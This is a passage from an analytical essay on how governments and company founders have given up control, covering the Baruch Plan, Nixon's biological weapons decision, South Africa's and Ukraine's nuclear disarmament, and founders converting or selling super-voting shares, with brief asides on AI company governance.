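President Truman chose Bernard Baruch to present the American plan largely because Congress and conservatives found him acceptable. Baruch, a 75-year-old financier who had advised presidents since the First World War, refused to be a "messenger boy" for the consultants. He kept the Authority but left more of the mining and refining to private industry, and he added punishments.

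In his speech of June 14, printed in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), Baruch called for "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" of any country that broke the agreement. The offenses ranged from holding a bomb illegally to interfering with the Authority's work. Under the United Nations Charter, any of the five permanent members of the Security Council could veto such punishment, and Baruch wanted to end the veto in these cases. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only after the control system was working and the penalties were in place.

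This reversed American policy from a year before, when the United States had supported the veto because it did not want other countries to send American forces into a war without its consent. Acheson, Lilienthal and their colleagues opposed Baruch's penalties as unworkable. Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann also thought the argument about the veto was pointless, because the only real sanction against a great power that broke the agreement would be war, and other countries could go to war without a Security Council vote.

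### Why each side wanted the other to move first

Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the steps in the opposite order. Countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months of the treaty taking effect, and then consider how to make sure that everyone had complied. Each country would punish violators under its own laws, and the Security Council veto would stay.

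Both sides feared giving up something they could never get back. The Americans saw the bomb as a substitute for the army they had sent home. If they destroyed it and the Soviet Union then refused inspection, they could not know whether Soviet scientists were secretly building one. Truman told Baruch that the country should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure that others could not arm.

The Soviet Union had no bombs to give up. Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, wrote that the Russians had only two things to bargain with, American ignorance of their scientific progress and of their uranium. Baruch's plan asked them to disclose this information at the start, while the United States decided whether to continue. A survey would also have revealed the locations of Soviet mines and laboratories to American bomber crews, and several American generals favored attacking the Soviet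 Union before it had a bomb.

Suppose, for illustration, that each side values what it holds at 10. Secrecy accounts for 8 of the Soviet Union's 10, and the first survey would end it. Bombs and plants account for 9 of the United States' 10, and they would be given up last. If the Americans walked out after the first stage, they would have given up 1 and the Soviet Union 8. Under Gromyko's plan, the Americans would have given up nearly everything before any inspector entered the Soviet Union. Schelling's remedy of small instalments works best when each side can match the other's, which is difficult here because a government can hand over its bombs one at a time but can't gradually reveal the location of a secret laboratory.

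Zaidi and Dafoe call the stages a hidden American veto, since the United States could stop early and lose little. They also point out that no timetable could have solved the problem of inspection. Inspection thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have exposed the Soviet Union to attack, so Stalin would not have accepted it. The Americans also had reason to hide how few bombs they had. One war plan of January 1946 assumed that the Air Force had 196 bombs, when the country had about seven. Truman was visibly shocked when Lilienthal told him the number in 1947.

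The Soviet Union changed its position somewhat in November 1946, when Stalin approved a call for permanent international inspection within the Security Council system, according to the historian David Holloway in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. But the Soviet Union would accept only periodic visits to declared sites, and it offered almost nothing on finding hidden ones. At the end of December the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission approved Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet Union could still block the plan in the Security Council, and the talks continued without result until 1949.

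### Explanations of the failure

One explanation is that Stalin would have refused any plan. In August 1945 he had ordered a crash program to build a bomb, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. The Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* reports that in October 1946 a Soviet diplomat, A. A. Sobolev, told one of Baruch's aides that the Soviet Union wanted to pursue its own policies without outside control. Holloway describes documents showing that Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, chose their words carefully at the United Nations, but he adds that this does not mean they thought an agreement was possible or even desirable.

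Other accounts put more of the blame on the Americans. *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026) reports that Oppenheimer considered the Baruch Plan "a negotiating position, not a basis for agreement". He thought the United States should have dealt directly with top Soviet leaders instead of working through United Nations committees that had little power. Wu faults American officials for relying too heavily on a technical scheme and paying too little attention to what the Soviet Union needed. Some historians even suspect that Baruch designed the plan to fail.

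Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that there were more than enough reasons for the plan to fail. They doubt that better-informed officials or clearer proposals would have saved it without some much larger change, such as Stalin's death in 1945 or a rough balance of power between the two countries. They also find that American support for international control could be "tenuous and cynical". Some officials backed it because it was popular, and expected to blame the Soviet Union when it failed. Byrnes set up Acheson's committee partly to keep Congress from controlling atomic diplomacy. Baruch and his team preferred no agreement to a weaker one, because they expected the United States to stay ahead for decades. By mid-1946, about when Baruch gave his speech, the administration had lost any hope it had of an agreement and was negotiating for propaganda.

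Sincere supporters also had little to lose. In September 1945, just before he retired, Secretary of War Henry Stimson argued for an agreement with the Soviet Union. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that he saw a chance to leave a legacy at little personal risk, and they advise reformers to look for officials who are about to leave office. These officials may give good advice, but the control they offer to surrender will soon pass to someone else.

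There is strong evidence that Stalin would have refused the American offer, but this doesn't show whether the offer was sincere. No one accepted its conditions, so Truman never had to decide whether to dismantle a bomb. Whoever makes a conditional offer gives up nothing until others accept it, and this is also true of the offers some AI companies have made.

### Nixon renounces biological weapons

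On November 25, 1969, Nixon announced that the United States would destroy its biological weapons and limit its research to defenses such as vaccines, a decision the U.S. State Department describes as unilateral. He hoped it would help persuade the Senate to ratify the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of chemical and biological weapons in war, but the Senate did not do so until December 1974.

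Nixon gave up biological weapons, which his own defense secretary, Melvin Laird, no longer wanted. Germs take days to make people ill, so they cannot stop an advancing army. Wind and sunlight make their effects hard to predict, and an infectious disease may spread to the attacker's own troops or to neutral countries. Nixon called the consequences "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable". Biological weapons are also cheaper than nuclear ones, so by developing them the United States was showing poorer countries how to threaten it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff still wanted to keep the ability to make them.

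Politics also influenced Nixon's decision to renounce biological weapons. In 1968 thousands of sheep had died near an Army testing ground in Utah after a nerve gas trial, and critics at home and abroad objected to American use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam. Charles Yost, the American representative at the United Nations, warned that his delegation would face considerable difficulty without a settled policy, according to document summaries in the U.S. State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*. The biologist Matthew Meselson had been arguing against the weapons to Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser and a former Harvard colleague. A case study summarized in the Virtual Biosecurity Center's *President Nixon's Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program* (2013) attributes the decision to international,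 domestic, bureaucratic and personal factors.

Nixon gave up germ weapons but kept thousands of nuclear warheads and a large stock of nerve gas, which he promised only not to use first. The first instruction in the National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969) was to stop using the joint term "chemical and biological warfare". Separating the two let him renounce only the biological weapons. When his speechwriter William Safire asked whether the country should keep a few germ weapons as a deterrent, Nixon replied that he would answer a germ attack with nuclear weapons.

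In 1971 and 1972 workers at Pine Bluff Arsenal in Arkansas destroyed the main stocks of weapons meant for use against people, including anthrax bacteria, and the government turned part of the Army's laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland into a cancer research center. But in 1975 a Senate committee revealed that Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) officials had disobeyed Nixon's order, which he had extended to toxins in February 1970. They had kept about 11 grams of shellfish poison, enough to kill thousands of people. The amount had no military importance, but the case shows that a president may not know whether subordinates have carried out an order to destroy something small enough to fit in a freezer.

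### The convention without inspectors

Nixon's decision cleared the way for the Biological Weapons Convention, which countries began signing in April 1972. Its members promise never to develop, produce or stockpile biological agents in types or quantities that have no peaceful justification. The convention has no inspectors. A government that suspects another of cheating can complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Baruch had refused to give up the bomb on such terms in 1946, but by 1972 the United States had already given up its germ weapons, so joining the convention required it to give up little more.

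The Soviet Union signed the treaty and then enlarged its own program. From about 1973 it hid much of the work inside Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian drug and vaccine organization, and tens of thousands of people eventually worked on the weapons. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. Meselson at first found their account plausible, but after the Soviet Union collapsed he led the investigation that disproved it. Western governments learned the scale of the program only when a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the program had existed.

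This doesn't show that Nixon made a mistake, because he had judged the weapons useless whatever the Soviet Union did, and the United States did not need them to deter a Soviet attack. But Soviet leaders did not follow his example, partly because they could not check that he had done what he announced. Ken Alibek, who became Biopreparat's deputy head, later wrote that he had believed the Americans were lying until he toured their old sites in December 1991 and found no weapons work. Inspections might have corrected that belief twenty years earlier, but bacteria are harder to monitor than uranium, because a laboratory can grow a new stock from a tiny sample, and the same equipment makes vaccines. Governments negotiated inspection rules for the Biological Weapons Convention in the late 1990s, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001.

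### South Africa dismantles its bombs in secret

South Africa is the only country that has built its own nuclear weapons and then given them all up. F. W. de Klerk, president from 1989 to 1994, dated the decision to build a "limited nuclear deterrent" to 1974, though NTI's *South Africa Nuclear Overview* notes that other sources give different dates. By 1989 the country had six finished bombs of a simple "gun-type" design, in which an explosive charge fires one piece of enriched uranium into another. Some accounts give the number as seven because they include an unfinished one.

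De Klerk ordered the program to end soon after he took office. Technicians took the bombs apart in 1990 and 1991, melted down the uranium and returned it to the country's atomic energy corporation. Because it had dismantled its bombs, South Africa could join the Non-Proliferation Treaty on July 10, 1991 as a country without nuclear weapons. Such countries promise not to acquire them and accept inspection by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The Belfer Center points out that the list of nuclear material South Africa gave the agency that year did not mention the weapons program. De Klerk disclosed the program only on March 24, 1993, after years of outside suspicion, and invited the inspectors to see what remained.

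The inspectors had already been working on the problem for more than a year. In November 1991 a team of senior IAEA officials began to check whether South Africa had declared all its enriched uranium, as von Baeckmann, Dillon and Perricos (1995), in *Nuclear verification in South Africa*, recount. They compared the operating logs of the nuclear plants with the accounts of material from the same periods, and analyzed the material itself. In outline, the sum they had to check was

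uranium enriched − uranium used or lost = uranium in store.

If the enrichment plant had made much more enriched uranium than South Africa could now account for, somebody might have hidden a bomb. The plant's total production was hard to calculate because it had closed in 1990, its output had varied, and an unknown amount of enriched uranium had gone into its waste. After de Klerk's speech, the agency added nuclear weapons experts to the inspection team, and von Baeckmann and colleagues write that the team's task grew to include the history of the weapons program. The inspectors visited the workshops, interviewed staff, traced the uranium from each bomb back into storage, and watched workers fill in two shafts that South Africa had dug for a nuclear test in the Kalahari Desert. They concluded that the amounts of uranium were consistent with what South Africa had told them.

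South Africa's government said it had destroyed the drawings and computer software for the bombs, according to Nonpro Archive's *South Africa* (2023). That kept the designs away from anyone who might sell or copy them, but it also removed evidence, which made part of the inspectors' work harder. They managed because they could still read the plant's production records and measure the uranium. *Lessons learned from dismantlement of South Africa's biological, chemical, and nuclear weapons* notes that no foreign body made a similar check on the country's chemical and biological weapons programs.

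South Africa also kept the uranium from its bombs, under IAEA seals and cameras, and later American governments failed to persuade it to give the material up. A future government could make new bombs from the uranium, but inspectors would probably notice if anyone removed it.

### Why de Klerk did it

De Klerk said he gave up the bombs because the threat had gone. South Africa had built them when it feared a Soviet-backed attack from Angola, where Cuban troops were fighting on the Angolan government's side. In December 1988 Cuba agreed to withdraw, and South Africa agreed to the independence of neighboring Namibia. A year later the Berlin Wall had fallen. The bombs never had much military use, since South Africa planned mainly to reveal them in an emergency to frighten Western countries into helping.

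The second motive was to reduce South Africa's isolation. Other countries had imposed sanctions because of apartheid, the system of white minority rule, and suspicion about the bomb added to the country's troubles. By joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty, South Africa could start repairing relations with the West and regain access to nuclear trade while giving up fairly little.

Many observers suspect a third motive, which was to keep the bombs from a future African National Congress (ANC) government. De Klerk lifted the ban on the ANC on February 2, 1990, released Nelson Mandela nine days later, and gave the written order to dismantle the bombs on February 26. American officials worried about what an ANC government with friends in Libya and Cuba might do with nuclear weapons, and some white South Africans surely did too. De Klerk denied that this had influenced him. But he did not tell the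 ANC about the bombs, and none were left by the time Mandela became president in 1994.

The changed threat best explains why de Klerk could give up the bombs without much loss, and the end of isolation explains what he hoped to gain. Neither fully explains the secrecy and speed, but the coming transfer of power does. If the transfer was part of his motive, he was deciding what his successor could control rather than giving up control he expected to keep. The world still had six fewer bombs, and the ANC, which had long opposed nuclear weapons, did not try to rebuild them.

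### What Ukraine had

When the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, about 1,900 of its long-range nuclear warheads were in Ukraine, along with several thousand smaller ones that Russia removed by May 1992. On paper, this was the third-largest nuclear arsenal in the world. But the equipment and codes needed to launch the missiles were in Moscow. Ukraine's soldiers guarded the sites, and its president claimed a right to block a launch from Ukrainian territory, though he could not order one.

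In Aghion and Tirole's terms, Ukraine claimed formal authority over weapons that Russia really controlled. Before independence, Ukraine had promised to become a non-nuclear state, and it repeated the promise in a 1992 agreement with the United States. But in November 1993 its parliament declared that Ukraine owned the weapons and would give them up only in return for compensation and security guarantees.

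Ukraine gained from the delay. In January 1994 Russia agreed to send fuel for Ukraine's nuclear power stations in exchange for the uranium in the warheads, and the United States promised more money for dismantling missiles. Ukraine needed both, because its economy was collapsing and it depended on Russian gas. Trains began taking warheads to Russia that spring, and the last ones left by June 1996. An arms treaty let American inspectors count the empty silos and bombers, so the transfer itself was not in doubt.

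### The Budapest Memorandum

On December 5, 1994, Russia, the United States and Britain signed a memorandum with Ukraine in Budapest as it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The three countries promised to respect Ukraine's independence and borders, not to use force or economic pressure against it, and not to attack it with nuclear weapons except in self-defense. They also promised to ask the Security Council to act if anyone threatened or attacked Ukraine with nuclear weapons, and to consult if a question arose about any of these promises.

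None of them promised to defend Ukraine. American negotiators insisted on the English word "assurances" because "guarantees" might have implied a commitment like the one the United States has to its NATO allies. Ukraine's negotiators understood the difference and accepted "assurances" because they could get nothing stronger. The memorandum set no penalties for violations, and Russia could veto any action in the Security Council.

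In February and March 2014 Russia seized Crimea, then backed an armed revolt in eastern Ukraine. When the United States and Britain called for consultations, Russia's foreign minister refused to meet his Ukrainian counterpart. Russia vetoed a Security Council resolution on Crimea, and another in February 2022 after it invaded the rest of the country. It argued that in the memorandum it had promised only not to use nuclear weapons, but the text contradicts this. The United States and its allies imposed sanctions, and after 2022 they sent Ukraine large amounts of arms and money, though the memorandum required neither.

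The first section's inequality predicts this failure. The chance of enforcement was close to zero, so Russia had little reason besides its reputation to keep its promise. Ukraine had also handed the warheads to Russia, which was both the country most likely to attack it and one of the guarantors. South Africa, in contrast, did not give its bombs to anyone or depend on anyone's promise afterwards.

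Finland and Sweden, which had stayed out of military alliances for decades, applied to join NATO within three months of Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine because they wanted a commitment to mutual defense. Ukraine's foreign ministry said in December 2024 that, after the Budapest Memorandum, it would accept no substitute for NATO membership. North Korea had already concluded from Libya's experience that giving up a nuclear program leaves a government open to attack, and the invasion of Ukraine made that conclusion easier to defend. Libya gave up its program in 2003, and its ruler, Muammar Gaddafi, fell in 2011 after NATO bombed his forces.

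### Whether Ukraine had a deterrent to give up

Scholars still dispute whether Ukraine could have deterred Russia by keeping the weapons. In 1993 the political scientist John Mearsheimer argued that Ukraine should keep them because it could not defend itself against Russia with conventional forces and no other country would defend it. Supporters of this view point out that Ukraine held the warheads and had a skilled missile industry. A factory in Dnipropetrovsk had built some of the missiles, and a firm in Kharkiv had made guidance systems. Ukrainian engineers might have replaced the launch controls within a year or two.

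Critics reply that Ukraine could not have deterred Russia with weapons it could not fire. The long-range missiles were built to reach the United States and were poorly suited to targets in nearby Russia. The warheads needed regular maintenance that only Russian plants could provide, and Ukraine had no factory to make new ones. While Ukrainian engineers worked on the launch controls, Russia might have attacked the sites, and Western governments would probably have cut off aid to a new state that could not pay for its fuel.

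Ukraine had no usable deterrent in 1994, as the critics say, but it had a chance of building one, and that chance worried Russia and the United States enough for them to compensate Ukraine for giving it up. A country with working bombs, such as North Korea, would be giving up much more, so Ukraine's experience is an even stronger reason for such a country not to accept the same kind of promise. It is weaker evidence that refusing would have kept Ukraine safe, because trying to take control of the weapons might itself have started a war.

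## Converting or ending extra voting shares

Company founders can give up control without destroying anything, because their control comes from their votes. Shareholders elect the board of directors, which hires and fires the chief executive. Most companies give each share one vote. Companies with dual-class stock also have super-voting shares, which carry more votes than ordinary shares but the same claim on profits. The founder and a few other insiders usually hold the super-voting shares, and the public buys the ordinary ones.

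In 1980, only one of the 71 companies that went public in the United States had dual-class stock, compared with 37 of 90 in 2025, including 15 of 31 technology companies (Ritter 2026, *Initial Public Offerings*). When SpaceX went public in June 2026, Elon Musk owned about 42 percent of the equity but controlled more than 80 percent of the votes (Adams and Ferreira 2026, *The Governance of Dual-Class Firms*).

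### How a small stake becomes a majority

Suppose a company has 100 shares. The founder owns 10 of them, with ten votes each, and the public owns 90, with one vote each. The founder has 100 of the 190 votes, or 52.6 percent, although she owns only 10 percent of the company. If she converts her shares into ordinary ones, she has 10 votes out of 100.

She can't sell many shares and keep her majority, because super-voting shares usually turn into ordinary ones when their owner sells them. If she sells one of her ten, she has 90 votes out of 181, slightly less than half. If the company instead issues ten new ordinary shares to raise money, she has 100 votes out of 200, which is also short of a majority.

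| Founder's share of the equity | Votes with ten-vote shares | Votes after conversion |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 71.4% | 20% |
| 15% | 63.8% | 15% |
| 10% | 52.6% | 10% |
| 9% | 49.7% | 9% |
| 5% | 34.5% | 5% |

If each of the founder's shares has *k* votes and nobody else has super-voting shares, she keeps her majority as long as her share of the equity is more than

1 ÷ (*k* + 1).

She needs just over 9.1 percent of the equity with ten votes a share, 1.4 percent with 70, and a third of one percent with 300.

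### Conversions, buyouts and sunset clauses

A founder can end her extra votes by voluntarily converting her shares, or the company can buy the votes from her. Unification is when a company puts all its shares into a single class with equal votes. A sunset clause in the company's charter may also end the extra votes at a set date or event.

Some sunset clauses take effect when the founder's stake falls below a set percentage. How much this limits her depends on the number of votes per share. In the example above, the founder would lose her majority when her stake fell to 9.1 percent, before a clause with a 5 percent threshold took effect. The clause would still cut her share of the vote from about 35 percent to 5 percent. If her shares had 70 votes each, the same clause would end her majority at 5 percent, when she could otherwise have kept it until she owned 1.4 percent.

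Other clauses take effect when the founder leaves or dies. For example, the special voting share held by Anthropic's seven founders ends after 90 days with fewer than three of them remaining (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*).

A founder can put off both kinds of sunset by not selling and not leaving. Kim and Michaely, whose research Adams and Ferreira survey, found that two-thirds of dual-class companies had sunset clauses but that most of these depended on the controller's own choices. Only 15 percent of the dual-class companies that went public between 1994 and 2015 had combined their shares into a single class by the end of that period.

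A founder's extra votes can be set to end on a fixed date, whatever she does later. *The Untenable Case for Perpetual Dual-Class Stock* (Bebchuk and Kastiel, 2017) proposes that they end after a period such as ten or fifteen years, unless shareholders unconnected with the controller vote to extend them. If the controller could vote too, a founder with 52.6 percent of the votes could extend her own control forever. The founder has to agree to the end date when she first sells shares to the public, before anyone knows how much control will be worth. This avoids the weakness of an ordinary promise, which becomes more tempting to break as the technology succeeds.

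### Zynga and Magna

Zynga, a maker of online games, went public in 2011 with three classes of shares, which carried one, seven and 70 votes per share. On May 2, 2018, its co-founder Mark Pincus announced that he was converting his super-voting shares into ordinary ones, apparently without payment. Bloomberg's *Zynga Founder Mark Pincus Cancels His Super-Voting Share Power* (2018) reported that his share of the votes fell from about 70 percent to about 10 percent. It called the move rare and said it could make Zynga easier to take over.

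Pincus told GamesBeat that the change would simplify Zynga's stock. He was already withdrawing from management when he gave up his extra votes, moving from executive chairman to non-executive chairman of the board.

The conversion would have been hard to reverse. Since 1994, American stock exchanges have let companies go public with unequal votes but have barred listed companies from reducing existing shareholders' votes. Pincus could have bought more ordinary shares, but Zynga could not simply have given him back his old majority. Anyone could also check the change, because listed companies must publish their share structure.

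When Pincus gave up his extra votes, the other shareholders' portion of the vote rose from about 30 percent to about 90 percent. He did not choose who would use those votes, and any shareholder could sell to a new owner. In 2022 Take-Two Interactive, another games company, bought Zynga. A founder who wants the votes to serve a particular purpose has to give them to a body set up for that purpose, as the owners of the clothing company Patagonia did.

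Frank Stronach, the founder of the Canadian car-parts maker Magna, was paid for his votes. His family trust owned less than 1 percent of Magna's equity but had 66 percent of the votes, because each of the trust's shares carried 300 votes. In May 2010 Magna proposed to buy these shares for $300 million in cash and nine million ordinary shares. The offer was worth about $863 million at the share price before the announcement, according to Osler's *Key lessons from the Magna decisions*.

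Mondaq puts the premium at $817 million. Without their extra votes, the trust's shares would have been worth only about $46 million, so nearly all of the payment was for control. In return for giving up control of the old business, Stronach was also to receive $120 million in consulting fees over four years and control of a new joint venture in a newer technology, electric vehicles, according to Canadian Plastics' *Magna, Stronach buyout to go ahead*.

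Several large Canadian pension funds fought the deal. One of them, the Canada Pension Plan Investment Board, argued that the deal would set a dangerous precedent. Miller Thomson, a law firm, notes that Magna had not provided several of the usual signs of fairness, including an independent opinion on the price and a recommendation from the board. But about 75 percent of the ordinary shareholders who voted supported the deal, and two Ontario courts approved it. The deal closed on August 31, 2010, and every Magna share then had one vote.

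The ordinary shareholders gained control of the board, but the deal diluted their stake by about 11 percent. Stronach could bargain for a high price because he could refuse to sell, whereas Fermi had to negotiate over a patent the government was already using.

### Facebook's non-voting shares

Mark Zuckerberg wanted to give away his wealth and keep voting control of Facebook, but with ordinary dual-class stock he would eventually have had to choose between them. In April 2016 Facebook proposed giving every shareholder two new non-voting shares for each share they held. In the 100-share example, the founder would then own 10 super-voting shares and 20 non-voting shares, out of 300 in total. She could sell or give away all 20 non-voting shares and still have 52.6 percent of the votes with 3.3 percent of the equity.

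Shareholders who sued to stop Facebook's plan for a new share class argued that it would let Zuckerberg cut his stake from about 15 percent to 5 percent while keeping more than half of the votes, according to Brattle, a consulting firm that worked on their side. Their lawyer said 80 percent of minority shareholders had voted against it. The proposal passed anyway because Zuckerberg held about 60 percent of the votes, as BNN Bloomberg's *Facebook abandons new share class after lawsuit* reports.

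Facebook's board dropped the plan on September 21, 2017, five days before the start of the trial, at which Zuckerberg was expected to testify. He said Facebook's shares had risen so much that he could pay for his philanthropy and keep voting control for "20 years or more", according to the Daily Herald. He planned to sell between 35 million and 75 million of his more than 400 million shares over the next 18 months.

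Zuckerberg kept all his votes when he abandoned the plan. The lawsuit only meant that he would still lose his majority if he sold enough shares. Google had created a similar class of shares after settling with its own shareholders, and IAC, an internet company, dropped its plan for one in 2017 after shareholders sued. Snap sold only non-voting shares when it went public in March 2017, so its public investors had no votes to lose.

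### What happened at companies that unified their shares

Companies tend to become more valuable after they unify their shares, though it isn't clear that unification is the cause. Lauterbach and Pajuste's *The Long-Term Valuation Effects of Voluntary Dual Class Share Unifications* (2015) compares 121 companies in seven European countries that unified voluntarily between 1996 and 2009 with 190 dual-class companies that did not.

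Lauterbach and Pajuste used Tobin's Q, the ratio of a company's market value to the recorded value of its assets, and adjusted it for each company's industry. Through the third year after unification, Q rose by about 0.165 more at the companies that unified than at the others. That difference is around a tenth of the unifying companies' average Q beforehand.

The gain depended on whether the controlling shareholders sold shares. If they sold none in the year of unification or the year after, Q rose by 0.29. If they did sell, Q jumped and then lost almost all of the gain. Lauterbach and Pajuste suspect that some controllers used investors' enthusiasm to sell at inflated prices, but they can't rule out ordinary trading. Where the controllers sold out completely, new controlling shareholders replaced them, so the public did not gain control.

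Most controllers also kept a lot of power. The largest shareholder's average share of the votes fell from 46.9 percent to 36.9 percent in the year of unification. A block of that size can often decide a shareholders' vote, because many small shareholders do not take part. The reduction did last, unlike in Israel, where a law in effect forced companies to unify and the controlling shareholders regained most of their lost votes over the following years.

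### Why the gains may not come from unification

The companies that unified had chosen to do so. Even beforehand, investors valued them more highly than the rest, and their largest shareholders had fewer votes. *Private Benefits of Control and Dual‐Class Share Unifications* (Maury and Pajuste, 2011), which also studied seven European countries, found that companies were more likely to unify if they had good growth prospects and needed outside money. The value of such companies might have risen without any change in voting rights.

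Companies were also more likely to unify their shares when the controlling shareholder had less to gain from control. Economists call these gains "private benefits", meaning anything a controller gets from the company that other shareholders don't, such as an inflated salary or favorable deals with the controller's other businesses. If controllers who were exploiting their companies rarely unified the shares, a study of those who did can't show what would happen if the others were required to.

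Lauterbach and Pajuste tried to reduce the problem by pairing 104 of the unifying companies with others that seemed about equally likely to unify. The gain at companies whose controllers did not sell stayed at about 0.30. However, matching can only account for what researchers can observe, and a controller may unify because he privately expects good news. The study also left out most companies that had disappeared from the stock market, including 140 of the 340 that had not unified.

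Laws that force every company to unify its share classes avoid part of this problem, because controllers don't choose whether to take part. The results of these laws are mixed. A study of the Israeli unifications found no statistically significant lasting rise in value. Adams and Ferreira describe research by Moortgat and colleagues on Belgium, where parliament abolished dual-class shares in 1934. Share prices rose strongly at companies that had adopted dual-class shares after their founding, and fell slightly at those that had used them from the start. Adams and Ferreira warn that the test does not account for one law moving many share prices together, which can make chance movements look significant.

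### The case for founder control and the case against it

Supporters of dual-class stock argue that founders understand their companies better than outside investors and need protection from pressure for quick profits. Google's founders told buyers in 2004 that investing meant making an "unusual long term bet on the team". Critics reply that the same shares also protect founders who are wrong. Solomon (2019), in *The Importance of Inferior Voting Rights in Dual-Class Firms*, adds that controllers with a small stake have weak incentives to serve other shareholders. If a company spends $1 million on something that benefits only its founder, and she owns 10 percent of the equity, the spending costs her $100,000. If her stake falls to 5 percent, it costs her $50,000, and the other shareholders still can't remove her.

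Extra voting shares are associated with higher company valuations at first. *The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation* (Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste, 2022) matched 563 American dual-class companies with single-class companies similar in industry, size, profitability and date of going public. At the end of the year they went public, the dual-class companies had an average Q of 3.20, about 14 percent higher than the 2.81 average for the single-class companies. The advantage was concentrated in companies run by founders aged 49 or younger.

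Ritter found that technology companies with dual-class stock returned an average of 42.7 percent over their first three years on the market, while those with a single class returned 19.7 percent. Compared with similar companies that had been listed for longer, the dual-class group did 18.6 percentage points better and the single-class group did 2.4 points worse. Outside technology, the gap between the two groups was small, and both did worse than similar companies.

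Three years is too short to test the main objection to permanent founder control. Bebchuk and Kastiel argue that its benefits fade, while its drawbacks grow as founders sell down their stakes. In the companies that Cremers and colleagues studied, the premium had turned into a discount by about seven to nine years after going public. Over the first eight years, the average gap between insiders' share of the votes and their share of the equity grew from about 15 to 23 percentage points, and the companies where it widened lost the most value.

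This pattern doesn't prove that founder control first helped these companies and later harmed them. Investors may have been so eager to buy into some companies that the founders could demand both a high price and extra votes, and that enthusiasm may then have faded. Cremers and colleagues say they can't rule this out, but note that it wouldn't explain why companies with widening gaps lost more value.

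Evidence on whether extra votes keep chief executives in their jobs is also mixed. Aran, Broughman and Pollman, whose study Adams and Ferreira summarize, compared 79 dual-class companies with similar single-class ones. Chief executives typically lasted 5.6 years after going public at dual-class companies and 4.4 years at single-class ones, but takeovers, which were twice as common at single-class companies, accounted for the whole difference. Boards at both kinds of company replaced about 7 percent of chief executives a year. This weakens the claim that extra votes make a chief executive impossible to remove, but a founder who leaves the job can still keep the votes and choose the next board.

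Defenders also say that nobody has to buy these shares and investors who dislike the terms can pay less. Solomon replies that index funds, which must hold whatever is in a market index, can't easily refuse. Banning dual-class stock might not help the public, because founders could respond by selling less stock to the public, which would leave outsiders with even less say.

Adams and Ferreira conclude that the evidence does not yet show whether dual-class stock raises or lowers a company's value. The evidence supports a time limit more than a ban, since the costs seem to appear later and founders seldom end the arrangement themselves.

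These studies measure investors' gains and losses, not whether a company will use a powerful technology well. Musk raised that issue in 2025, when he asked for more control over Tesla, which has only one class of shares. He said he was uncomfortable with "building a robot army here and then being ousted" on the advice of firms that tell shareholders how to vote. Converting a founder's shares would mean that one person no longer decided how to use the technology, but that control could pass to whoever bought the most stock.

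### When founders convert

A founder who converts her extra voting shares bears the whole loss of control but gets only part of the financial gain. Suppose a company is worth $10 billion and conversion would add 5 percent, or $500 million. A founder with 10 percent of the equity would gain $50 million. If control is worth $200 million to her, she will refuse, although the other shareholders would gain $450 million. They could pay her the $150 million difference and still be $300 million better off. Magna's shareholders made this kind of deal.

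Without a payment, the founder has less reason to convert as she sells shares. If she held 5 percent of the equity, she would gain only $25 million from unification. This may help explain why only about 18 percent of the 695 dual-class companies in Cremers and colleagues' full sample unified within nine years, and why the rate peaked between the fourth and sixth years and then fell.

Founders are more willing to convert their extra voting shares when control is worth little to them, and many companies have unified their share classes because they needed money. About 41 percent of the unifying companies in Maury and Pajuste's research issued new shares afterwards. *Timing and Wealth Effects of German Dual Class Stock Unifications* (Dittmann and Ulbricht, 2004) found that German companies were more likely to unify if they were short of money or if their managers were less entrenched. The companies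 that unified rose in value by an average of 4 percent on the day of the announcement.

Public criticism can add to the pressure. In *The Media and Firm Reputation Roles in Corporate Governance Improvements*, Lauterbach and Pajuste (2017) found that companies were more likely to merge their share classes voluntarily when the media criticized dual-class shares.

Controllers often profit from giving up votes even when nobody pays them to do it. Lauterbach and Pajuste's earlier study included 94 European companies whose super-voting shares were listed on a stock exchange. Those shares beat the market by an average of 48 percent over three years, from the year before unification to the year after.

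Founders also convert their super-voting shares when they are leaving, as Pincus partly was. Corporate parents seem to give up their extra votes more readily than founders do. Adams and Ferreira report that Field and Lowry studied subsidiaries whose parent companies had sold part of them to the public and kept the super-voting shares. Within five years, 30 percent of these subsidiaries had merged their share classes into one, compared with 6 percent of similar dual-class companies without a corporate parent.

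Pincus comes closest to a founder who gave up a secure voting majority and got nothing in return, but he was no longer running Zynga. Founders who are still in charge have less reason to do the same if they can raise money privately, because they can then refuse investors who demand equal votes. Aggarwal and colleagues found that founder-controlled companies with dual-class stock rose from 3 percent of companies going public in 1994–2006 to 19 percent in 2017–2019. They attribute the increase partly to the growing supply of private capital.

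## Transferring a company to a foundation or trust

Unlike a founder who converts extra voting shares, one who gives the company to a foundation or a purpose trust can choose who will use the votes. A foundation of this kind is a nonprofit body without owners that holds a controlling stake in a business and follows a charter the founder wrote. A purpose trust exists to pursue a stated aim and has no individual beneficiaries. Foundations control the brewer Carlsberg, the drug maker Novo Nordisk and the optics company Zeiss, and a purpose trust has controlled the clothing company Patagonia since 2022. (The OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust draw on similar ideas.)

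### Separating votes from profits

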